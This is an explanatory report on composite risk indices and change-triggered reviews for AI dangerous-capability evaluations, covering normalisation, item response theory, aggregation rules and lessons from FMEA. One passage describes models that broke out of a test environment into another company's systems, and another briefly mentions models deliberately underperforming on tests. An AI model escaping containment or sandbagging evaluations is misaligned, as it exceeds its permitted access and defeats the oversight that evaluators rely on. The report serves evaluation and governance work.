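# Composite risk indices and change-triggered review for AI dangerous-capability evaluations

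## What a composite risk index is and what it can decide

A composite risk index is a single score calculated from the results of several tests using a stated formula. In AI safety, the tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that would help cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or developing a biological weapon. A change trigger is a rule that calls for a fuller review of the model when the score, or one of its parts, has moved by a stated amount since some reference point.

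The most realistic tests may have novices attempt a long stretch of a simulated attack, with and without a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) that these studies take so many resources that developers may be unable to run them on every model. Developers therefore need a less resource-intensive way to choose which models to test this way, and a composite risk index is one candidate.

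### What the tests measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Testers run a model inside a harness, which is the software, tools and settings around it, and these affect its results. For example, a model with internet access will perform differently on the same test from a model without it.

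According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers commonly run three kinds of assessment. A relative assessment takes days and compares a new model with one they have already evaluated, mostly on benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks). A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model has a particular skill that experts believe would help an attacker overcome a barrier to causing serious harm, such as talking a beginner through laboratory procedures. A threat simulation runs a large part of the attack scenario from end to end in a safe setting.

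Testing a single model therefore produces a long list of results. Anthropic publishes a "system card" with each of its Claude models, and the card for Claude Sonnet 5 has separate entries for designing RNA sequences, for predicting how the shell of a gene-therapy virus packages its contents, for AI research and for several cyber tests.

The results also come in unrelated units. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, gives some examples. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute measures the duration of the tasks that models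 can finish on their own.

Even two percentages can be hard to combine. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench and 42.4% on another called ExploitGym. Anyone who wants one number for Astra's skill with exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) has to decide how much each score should count. ExploitBench also can't measure any improvement in the next model, because Astra already has the maximum score.

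### Capability, safeguards and risk

Bengio and colleagues use a definition of risk that combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A model's skill is only one of the factors that affect that probability, so a high score on these tests does not by itself mean a high risk.

Risk also depends on who uses the model. CSIS pictures each attacker on a ladder. The attacker's existing money, expertise, equipment and access provide some of the rungs, and the AI model adds others. A model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so the same capability may take a well-equipped state program most of the remaining way up but leave a novice far from the top.

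Risk also depends on safeguards, which are measures that stop users from obtaining a model's dangerous help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. Suppose a strong model succeeds at half of all attack tasks, but its safeguards block 24 out of every 25 harmful requests. An attacker's chance of success on a single attempt is one in fifty. A much weaker model that succeeds at one task in fifty and has no safeguards gives the attacker the same chance. These figures are made up and the arithmetic ignores repeated attempts, but the example shows that two models can pose similar risk for different reasons. If somebody publishes a reliable way around the strong model's safeguards, the attacker's chance with that model rises from one in fifty to one in two. The attacker's chance with the weak model can't rise this way because it has no safeguards to bypass, though its successor may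 be more capable and equally unprotected.

Recent releases show developers treating capability and safeguards separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model reached "Critical" cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI released it after strengthening the protections. A group of testers would get access to its most advanced cyber capabilities first, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had set out. A capability index would place Astra near the top of its scale, but it would not measure the safeguards on which the argument for release rests.

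The opposite also happens, with capability growing while safeguards stay the same. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, monitors models from 15 developers. Its summary, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found in late 2025 that "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models while their safety levels stayed roughly the same.

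Whoever builds an index has to choose which of these things it measures. A formula that offsets capability with safeguards comes closer to measuring risk, but a better filter can then cancel out a jump in hacking skill, and a trigger tied to the total would miss both changes. Measuring capability alone avoids that problem, but a model that refuses to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Some developers therefore keep test-only versions that refuse less, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

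### From test results to a review

A hypothetical developer has tested an old model, A, and a new one, B, on four cyber skills with safeguards off. It scored each model on each skill from 0 to 100, where a higher score means a more capable attacker.

| Component | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| Building exploits | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Moving through a network | 20 | 45 | +25 |
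| Avoiding detection | 20 | 10 | −10 |

Each row is a component, a test result or group of results that enters the index. Here the components already share a scale. Real ones rarely do, and the step that converts odds ratios, task lengths and percentages to a common scale is normalisation. Next, each component gets a weight, the number that sets how much it counts. An aggregation rule then combines the weighted components. The simplest rule is a weighted sum, and with four equal weights of 0.25 it is just the average:

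Index of A = 0.25 × (60 + 40 + 20 + 20) = 35

Index of B = 0.25 × (50 + 35 + 45 + 10) = 35

A and B have the same index, although B's score for moving through a network is more than double A's. The gain of 25 points on that component exactly offsets the losses of 10, 5 and 10 on the others. This is called compensation, and it can happen with any average. A profile, such as the table above, lists the components without combining them, so the jump is visible.

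The developer then applies a rule to the score. A level threshold is a fixed score at which the developer must take a stated action. With a threshold of 50, neither model would require action. A change trigger compares the new model with a reference model, the last one that had a full review. If A is the reference and a 5-point change in the index triggers a review, B passes without one because its index is the same as A's. The developer could add a single-component override, which requires a review when any one component changes by a set amount. A 20-point override would require a review of B.

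We can't tell from the numbers alone whether B is more dangerous than A. An attacker who can break in but gets stuck on the first machine would gain a lot from B, while one who depends on stealth might prefer A. Real attacks combine such skills in sequence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as reported by CSIS, the models exploited an unknown vulnerability, escalated their privileges and moved across systems. Experts on intrusions have to judge whether a gain in one skill makes up for losses in the others along such a path, and they will only do so if something prompts them to.

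A trigger gives a false alarm when it fires although nothing real has changed, perhaps because the testers moved to a better harness and every score went up. It misses a change when something real has changed and it does not fire. If B's new skill at moving through networks is real, the averaged index with its 5-point trigger has missed a change.

### Three uses of a score

People ask an index to do three rather different jobs, and a score that is good enough for one may be useless for another.

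Ranking models is the most familiar use. It needs scores that are comparable across every model on the list, with meaningful gaps between them. *DeepSight* (2026), a toolkit for testing language models, ranks 14 of them by their average safety score over nine dimensions of frontier risk. The scores span about 13 percentage points, so neighbours are one point apart on average, and differences that small could easily depend on how much each dimension counts. No model leads on every dimension, and, as with A and B, some models with top overall scores still expose critical risks on particular dimensions. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model best resists a particular kind of misuse.

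Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger line requires more, because the number at the line has to correspond to some amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A score of 50 on a cyber index has no comparable unit. Koessler and colleagues judge that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. An index inherits that gap from its components and adds the problem of compensation, in which a low score on one component offsets a high score on another. Any mistake then directly affects the decision to release.

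The third job is deciding whether to look more closely. For this, the score only has to move when the model has changed in a way that deserves an expert's time, and the expert then assesses how dangerous the model is. Koessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. They call it a very imperfect proxy for risk but still recommend it as an initial filter for models that warrant further scrutiny, because it is easy to measure early.

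Google's handling of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the third use in practice, though without a composite index. The model reached none of the company's danger lines, but its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), records a significant increase in some capabilities, including its ability to help with cyberattacks. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on mitigations. The additional tests again found no model at a danger line. If this was a false alarm, it led to some extra testing and safety work that Google would probably have needed later.

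Triggering a review demands the least of the score, because the review can correct a false alarm. That takes days or a couple of weeks, going by the Frontier Model Forum's estimate for bottleneck assessments. But if the score misses a change, no review takes place to find it. The Forum observes that developers may choose to send too many models for further assessment, because overlooking a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test. An index used for this purpose can therefore tolerate some false alarms, but it should not stay at 35 while one of its four components more than doubles.

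### How developers decide at present

Developers generally run many tests and have people deliberate over the results, rather than calculating a risk score. Many have set capability thresholds in advance (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve published safety policies), but someone still has to judge whether the evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it based that conclusion on internal test results "in addition to expert assessments" (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) drew on a wide variety of evaluations to reach an "overall conclusion" that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one and that catastrophic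 risks remained low given current mitigations.

Formula-based risk indices come mainly from outside groups such as Concordia AI, though Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes a "capability trajectory" called AECI, next to a section on the reasoning behind its determination.

The two biology results above provide a fair argument for deliberation. An expert can conclude from them that AI, at least with mid-2025 models, greatly helped people write virology protocols but had not measurably helped them with laboratory work. A formula would combine the two results into a middling number that describes neither.

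The opposing argument is that outsiders can't check a company's deliberation or compare it with another company's. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* criticises developers' self-assessments for lacking standardisation and independent verification. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) calls for safety evaluations that yield "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The judgments are also getting harder. Anthropic decided in June 2026 that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but its system card, *Claude Fable 5*, calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

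An index that only triggers reviews would leave those judgments to the experts and determine only when they have to make one. The objection about the two biology results still applies, but with less force than it does to an index meant to replace the experts. It matters less that a trigger's middling number describes nothing in particular, provided the number changes when one of the results behind it does.

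## Choosing the components and putting them on one scale

The example of models A and B started with four components already chosen and scored from 0 to 100. A real developer has to choose the tests and convert their results to a common scale, and either step can change the index before anyone has discussed weights.

### Starting from a harm pathway

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) is a standard guide to this work. The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote it for people who rank countries on things like competitiveness. It advises first defining what is to be measured, then choosing indicators because they are desirable to measure rather than because they are available.

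Choosing the components of a danger index starts with a harm pathway, the steps that take an attacker from intention to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers writing threat scenarios with experts in the field, using historical data and projections of model capabilities, and then designing tests to fit the scenarios. Suppose our hypothetical developer is worried about an intruder who breaks into a company's network and stays there. The intruder has to find a flaw, build an exploit for it, move from the first machine to others and avoid detection, so the index has four components.

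*Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, notes that several combinations of capabilities can usually carry out the same threat, and that a model poses the risk if it meets the requirements of any one combination. In its example, a model that can only write targeted phishing emails is irrelevant to fully autonomous attacks on large corporate networks, but the risk changes dramatically once the model also has basic skill at exploitation and at moving through a network. An intruder who phishes an employee's password may not need a software flaw. A developer who takes that route seriously needs a phishing test, and probably a separate index for the route, because a low score on finding flaws would otherwise lower the index of a model that doesn't need to find any.

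### Duplicates and gaps

Developers who collect whatever tests exist tend to get many tests of some steps and none of others. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index to assess Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the benchmarks measured how well models build exploits. Epoch knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve.

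Epoch therefore used the index to judge exploit building. For evidence about finding flaws, it counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search had also risen sharply, so the count could not show how much of the increase came from a better model.

Two variations on the running example show how duplicate and missing tests affect the index. In the first, the developer adds a second exploit test so similar to the existing one that each model scores the same on both, and gives all five tests equal weight. In the second, the developer never had a test of moving through a network.

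| Tests in the index, equally weighted | Index of A | Index of B |
|---|---|---|
| The original four | 35 | 35 |
| The original four and a duplicate exploit test | 36 | 35 |
| The original four without moving through a network | 40 | 31.7 |

Including the duplicate raises the weight of building exploits from a quarter of the total to two-fifths, although nobody chose to raise it. The OECD gives the general rule that if two indicators with weights w₁ and w₂ measure the same thing, that thing has a weight of w₁ + w₂. Leaving out the network test gives the step it measures a weight of zero, and B looks much weaker than A because the index excludes B's one large gain.

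A simple fix for duplicates is to average the tests within each step before combining the steps. The two exploit tests then share one quarter of the weight, and both models return to 35. Steps with no test are harder to notice because they have no row in the table. A developer who writes down the pathway first can at least list these steps and report them as untested next to the index.

The OECD is wary of relying on correlation to find duplicates, because closely correlated measures can still capture different things. In an index of how ready countries were for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match), yet the two may reflect different aspects of adopting the technology. This matters even more for AI, since newer models tend to improve at most things at once. Finding flaws and avoiding detection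 could be closely correlated across models even though an attacker needs both. A better check is to ask whether a model could plausibly improve on one test without improving on the other.

### Converting the results

Some scores need adjusting before they are converted to a common scale. Guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test earns 25% on average, so the effective minimum is 25%. The effective maximum may also be below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether models can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and its creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities can be exploited in the default setting. Epoch therefore treated 65% as a full score. GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% would then become about 65% (42.4 ÷ 65).

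A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Some benchmarks in Epoch's cyber index count a single attempt, while one counts success in any of 16. A model that succeeds on one attempt in ten would succeed at least once in 16 independent attempts about 81% of the time. A developer can use either rule, but has to use the same one for every model on a given test.

Four conversions are common candidates. We can compare them using a hypothetical simulated attack with 32 steps. The weakest model on record completes 4 steps, model A completes 8, the strongest completes 12, and a human expert completes 20. A rival company then releases a model that completes 24.

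| Method | Formula | A before the rival's model | A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 100 × (x − lowest) / (highest − lowest) | 50 | 20 |
| Z-score | (x − mean) / standard deviation | 0 | −0.53 |
| Expert baseline | 100 × x / expert's result | 40 | 40 |
| Log-odds | ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share completed | −1.10 | −1.10 |

**Min-max** puts the weakest model at 0 and the strongest at 100. Before the rival's release, A scored 100 × (8 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 50. Afterwards it scored 100 × (8 − 4) / (24 − 4) = 20, although it still completes 8 steps. This can make a change trigger unreliable. Suppose B arrives next and completes 13 steps, which is 45 on the new scale. A developer who compares this with the 50 on file for A will record a decline, even though B completes five more steps than A. The developer can avoid the problem by fixing the two ends of the scale in advance, or by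 recalculating A's score whenever the ends move.

Min-max scaling also stretches small differences. If models' scores on a test range from 48% to 52%, a difference of one percentage point becomes 25 points on the converted scale, and much of that could be noise.

**Z-scores** measure how far a model is from the average, in units of the typical spread between models. They depend on which other models are in the set, so A's score falls here too. The OECD says that indicators with extreme values have a greater effect on a composite built from z-scores. That may suit an index meant to detect exceptional results, but it also means one freak result can dominate the composite.

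**An expert baseline** doesn't change when new models arrive, and its scores are easy to interpret because they show how far each model gets relative to an expert (40% for A and 65% for B). The Forum reports that developers sometimes use expert-level performance as a natural threshold, on the assumption that risk only becomes unacceptable as capabilities approach it. But someone has to test the experts, and their results depend on how long they have, what they may look up and how well the testers pay them for success. If too few experts are tested, or they are tired or poorly motivated, the baseline may be too low and make every model look more capable than it is.

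**Log-odds** are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A one-percentage-point gain adds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.04, while going from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 because it halves the failure rate. The logarithm of an odds ratio is on the same scale, so the 4.7 from the virology study becomes ln 4.7, or about 1.5.

Log-odds work poorly at the ends of the scale, because a score of 100% has infinite log-odds. A developer has to replace it with a value such as 99.9% (log-odds of 6.9) or 99% (4.6), and the choice is fairly arbitrary.

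The conversion can also determine which model scores higher. If we treat the original scores of A and B as percentages and average their log-odds, the two models no longer tie at 35. A gets −0.69 and B gets −0.75, mainly because B's fall from 20 to 10 on avoiding detection now offsets about two-thirds of its gain on moving through a network.

### Item response theory

All of these methods convert one test at a time, and they can't estimate how a model would score on a test it never took. Item response theory can do this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams.

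Each model has an ability, C. Each test has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a discrimination or slope, α, which determines how quickly scores rise as ability passes the test's difficulty. The formula is:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

If a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, C − D is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with ability along an S-shaped curve that flattens near 0% and 100%. Rearranging the formula gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D), so the log-odds of the score equal the slope α times the gap between ability and difficulty.

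Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty, 145.4 on Epoch's scale, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's ability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for separating models with abilities near that difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

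To see how the method joins tests, suppose that an old model scored 73% on an easy test and 27% on a medium one, that a new model scored 73% on the medium test and 27% on a hard one, and that every slope is 1. Only gaps between abilities and difficulties affect the scores, so we can set the medium test's difficulty at 0. The log-odds of 73% and 27% are about +1 and −1, which puts the old model's ability at −1 and the new model's at +1. The old model's 73% on the easy test puts its ability 1 above that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is −2. The same reasoning puts the hard test at +2. We can now predict how each model would score on the test it hasn't taken, which is about 5% for the old model on the hard test and about 95% for the new model on the easy test.

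With real results, the slopes are unknown and the scores never agree perfectly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. In this example, the easy and hard tests could be connected only because both models had taken the medium test.

Irregular uses a related idea to get one number from a set of graded tasks. It plots a model's success rate against difficulty and finds the difficulty at which success falls to a preset rate, such as 10%. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, the 10% point is 2.2 units above the model's ability. A low rate makes sense for attacks that someone can attempt many times.

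### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this approach to AI models in general. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They used each model's average score on a whole benchmark instead of the result on each question, as in traditional item response theory, because question-level results are often unavailable.

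Their method became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible abilities for each model as well as a best estimate. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says this change makes the estimates of uncertainty better justified. Anthropic has an internal version with many benchmarks of its own. Its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to notes titled *Epoch AI*.

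The index handles incomplete results rather well, but it doesn't remove the problems described above. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two of similar difficulty effectively doubles its weight. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that a model's score may also shift slightly when new results arrive for other models, because Epoch estimates everything together. A developer using this kind of index for a change trigger should take the new model's and the reference model's scores from the same calculation, never from an old report.

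Its main assumption is that one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this is not true and that they assumed it for simplicity. Even so, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained about 81% of the variation in models' results. Ability scores also explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can finish. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62%, across the 18 with enough data to compare.

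The exceptions are the problem for a danger index. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis that found a second dimension in the data, which its author named "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths. Epoch acknowledges that highly specialised models may receive low scores even if they are very capable in their own field. Model B is a mild case of such specialisation. If the four cyber tests had equal slopes, a single-ability fit would put A and B almost level, and B's jump in moving through networks would show up only as a gap between its predicted and actual scores on that test. A developer who uses this method should check those gaps as well as the ability score, or estimate several abilities, which takes more data.

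The method's estimates are also least certain for the most capable models, which matter most. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. By Epoch's formula, a model at 174 should score about 99.8% on ARC-AGI, and one at 184 about 99.97%. A ten-point gain in ability would raise the ARC-AGI score by only about 0.2 percentage points, so a single badly written question could affect the score more than the gain does. Near the middle of the curve, the same gain took a model from 25% to 72%.

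Once a model beats most of the tests, its results show that its ability is high but reveal little about how high. Epoch AI reduces this problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. Even so, Epoch AI estimated from its cyber index that Mythos Preview was 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend, compared with 1 to 5 months for the weaker GPT-5.5. Harder tests would help, but Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few models have done well on them yet.

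### Missing results

Item response theory handles missing results by using only the scores that exist. Whether that is safe depends on why the others are missing. The OECD distinguishes results that are missing for reasons unrelated to their value, or related only to other recorded data, from results that are missing because of what their value would have been. Its example of the second kind is high earners who decline to report their income. No statistical test can detect this pattern, and most methods for filling gaps assume that it is absent.

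This bias is often present with AI models, because developers may publish the results that flatter a model and leave out the rest. Epoch AI tries to limit it by running some benchmarks itself and by using independent leaderboards, which report scores whether they are good or bad. But strong results can also be missing. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, when every other model had failed all ten. Epoch's index left this result out because it used the average number of steps completed, which the Institute hadn't given.

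Suppose the developer has no result for B on moving through a network. It could fill the gap with the average of B's other three scores, which gives B an index of 31.7, or use A's score of 20, which gives 28.8. Both make B look weaker than A, although the full set of results would have given B 35. The OECD prefers methods that try several plausible values, since a single filled-in number hides the uncertainty. The crudest of these is to try the extremes, 0 and 100, which give B an index of 23.8 and 48.8. If the index is used to trigger a review, a range that wide is a reason to run the missing test.

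Refusals can make a missing result look like a low one. If B refused half of the network tasks and testers counted each refusal as a failure, its score would be about 22 instead of 45, barely above A's 20. A test-only version that refuses less avoids most of this problem, but testers also have to rule out deliberate underperformance, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

### Where safeguards go

If the index includes safeguards, a better filter can mask a large rise in a dangerous capability, as the running example shows. Suppose the developer adds a fifth component for weak safeguards, where 100 means no protection, and weights all five equally. A scores 50 on it and B, which has a better filter, scores 25. The index falls from 38 for A to 33 for B, even though B scores much higher on moving through networks.

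An average is also the wrong formula for measuring remaining risk. A filter that blocks nearly every harmful request makes all four skills less useful at once, so it would be better to multiply capability by the share of attempts that get through.

If an index triggers capability reviews, it is better to report safeguards separately, with their own trigger. The OECD's rule that the type of indicator must match the definition of the index supports this, as does current practice. Irregular excludes jailbreak tests, which try to get around a model's safeguards, from its capability levels, and the Forum's guidance on capability assessments leaves the effectiveness of new safeguards to other reports. With separate results, reviewers can see whether a model has become more capable, less protected or both.

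## Combining the components, or leaving them apart

Once the four components are on one scale, the developer needs an aggregation rule to combine them into a single score. The average gives models A and B the same score, 35, but other rules are possible. In the formulas below, x is a component's score and w is its weight, and all weights are equal in this example.

| Rule | Formula | Model A | Model B |
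|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Geometric mean | x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … | 31.3 | 29.8 |
| Product | p₁ × p₂ × …, where p = x / 100 | 0.96% | 0.79% |
| Maximum | the highest x | 60 | 50 |
| Minimum | the lowest x | 20 | 10 |
| Count | number of components at or above a line, here 30 | 2 | 3 |

B's score for moving through a network rises from 20 to 45, yet five of the six rules rank B equal to or below A. The exception is the count, which depends on the threshold the developer chooses. Both models have two components at or above a threshold of 40, but if the threshold is 15, A has four and B has three.

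### What each rule implies about an attack

A weighted sum makes sense when the components cause separate harms that add up, such as losses from fraud and ransomware. It makes less sense when the components are steps of one attack. A model that scored 100, 100, 0 and 0 would have an index of 50, well above A and B, although an attacker who relied on it entirely would never get past the first machine. In a weighted sum, high scores on the first two steps compensate for zeros on the others.

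A geometric mean limits compensation by penalising uneven scores. Its logarithm is the weighted sum of the components' logarithms, so it responds to percentage changes rather than to points. B's drop from 20 to 10 on avoiding detection lowers the index as much as a drop from 60 to 30 on finding flaws would. With its other scores unchanged, B would need almost 55 on moving through a network to match A, whereas 45 is enough under the average. That is reasonable if an attacker needs all four skills, but it also means the index falls while one dangerous skill more than doubles. The geometric mean also works badly near zero. A single score of 0 makes the index 0, and a rise from 1 to 2 in one score, which could easily be luck, increases the index by 19%, the same as a rise from 40 to 80.

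If each component is the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, the product is the chance that the whole attack succeeds, provided the attack needs every step and success at one step doesn't affect the others. For A, that is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96%. Apart from a change of scale, the equal-weight geometric mean is the fourth root of the product, so the two rules always rank models in the same order.

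Multiplying the scores assumes that the steps are independent, but some networks may be badly defended at every stage, so that an attacker who gets through one step will probably get through the next. In that case, the true chance of success is higher than the product and could be as high as the lowest single score, which is 20% for A. A simulation of the whole attack can show where between 0.96% and 20% the true chance lies, but separate tests of each skill can't.

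Using the minimum score assumes that an attack is only as strong as its weakest step. This fits an attacker who depends on the model for everything, but many attackers can supply a missing skill themselves or hire someone who has it. Also, B's score for moving through a network could rise to 100 without changing its minimum of 10.

The maximum suits alternative routes to the same harm, because an attacker can choose whichever works best, but it suits the steps of a single route poorly. Here it is just each model's score for finding flaws, so B could improve at everything else without changing it. The highest of many noisy scores is also likely to be inflated by luck. EuroSafeAI's index of AI models involves a similar choice between average and worst-case scoring.

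A count measures how many skills a model has to some useful degree. It is easy to explain, but if the threshold for a useful degree is a score of 30, a rise from 29 to 30 adds as much to the count as a rise from 5 to 95, and a rise from 45 to 95 adds nothing.

### Matching the rule to the pathway

Most threats combine steps and alternatives, so one rule is rarely enough. The developer can multiply the steps within each route and then take the maximum across routes. Suppose that two kinds of attacker worry our developer. A spy has to stay hidden for months and needs all four skills. A ransomware gang plans to lock every machine within hours and doesn't care if anyone notices, so it needs only the first three. If we treat the scores as independent chances of success, the results are:

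| Route | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Spy (four steps) | 0.96% | 0.79% |
| Ransomware gang (three steps) | 4.8% | 7.9% |
| Maximum of the two | 4.8% | 7.9% |

The index now rises by 64% from A to B. The test results are the same as before, but B's weakness at avoiding detection no longer offsets its new skill on a route where stealth is irrelevant. In this example, identifying the routes matters more than choosing between an average and a geometric mean.

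The maximum understates the danger if an attacker can try several routes. If two independent routes have a 5% and an 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.95 × 0.92), or 12.6%.

### Multiplying ratings

These calculations need scores that measure quantities, but some components are only ratings, such as an expert's score out of ten. The car industry's experience shows that multiplying ratings can cause problems.

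In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product or process could fail. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three ratings gives a Risk Priority Number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000. An analysis can have hundreds of entries, so teams use the RPN to decide what to fix first.

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares two failures. One threatens life or limb but is easy to detect (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2). The other is almost unnoticeable to customers and very hard to detect (severity 2, occurrence 6, detection 10). Both have an RPN of 120.

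That is compensation again, but the RPN also has a more basic problem. Its ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distances between them. In one traditional table, an occurrence rating of 4 stands for about one failure in 2,000 and a rating of 8 for about one in eight. Going from 4 to 8 therefore makes the failure 250 times as frequent but only doubles the RPN. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) includes this use of ranks as quantities among its reasons for calling the method "seriously flawed".

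The multiplication also produces an odd scale. Ciani, Guidi and Patrizi (2019), in *A Critical Comparison of Alternative Risk Priority Numbers*, point out that no combination of ratings produces 88% of the numbers in the range. Other numbers, including 120, come from 24 different combinations. One extra point of severity adds 64 to the RPN when occurrence and detection are both 8, but only 1 when both are 1.

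Ciani and colleagues compared several replacements. Adding the ratings removes the gaps, but up to 75 combinations share the same total. Using the ratings as exponents (3^S + 3^O + 3^D in the simplest version) leaves fewer ties, but the scores can exceed 100,000 and are very hard to interpret. None of the alternatives solved every problem without creating others.

Ties are probably a lesser problem than wrong ordering, since a formula could give every combination its own number and still rank them incorrectly. Adding ratings has a sound basis in one case, when each extra point multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor. The ratings are then logarithms, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

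In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a North American body, and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN, a calculated number, with Action Priority tables (AIAG, 2019). A single table covers all 1,000 combinations and gives most weight to severity, then to occurrence and then to detection (Gray, 2019, *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*). Each combination has a high, medium or low priority. If the priority is high, the team has to make an improvement or document why the existing measures are enough.

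In Barsalou's example, the new system gives the life-threatening failure a high priority and the unnoticeable one a low priority. It can reverse the old ranking, so that a failure with an RPN of 54 has a high priority while one with an RPN of 210 has a low one. Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to test whether the new system would reduce work. If teams act on both high and medium priorities, they take about as many actions as they would with an RPN threshold of 100, so the new system mainly changes which failures get attention.

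The change was gradual. In an earlier standard, SAE International, an engineering body, played down RPN thresholds as the main reason to act. Its *J1739* (2021) then introduced the Action Priority method.

An Action Priority table is still an aggregation rule, but people can inspect and dispute each entry separately. Our developer could build a similar table by sorting each of the four components into three bands. That would give 81 combinations, few enough for a panel of experts to go through one by one. The panel would have to decide explicitly whether a model with B's pattern deserves a review.

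### Risk matrices

Risk matrices can also mislead. A risk matrix is a table that assigns a rating, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of frequency and severity categories. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

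In a version of Cox's example, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 and always add up to 0.75, and the matrix divides both at 0.5. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 gets a medium rating because its frequency is high, although its risk (frequency times severity) is only 0.065. A hazard with a frequency of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 gets a low rating, although its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard here is a smaller risk than every low one.

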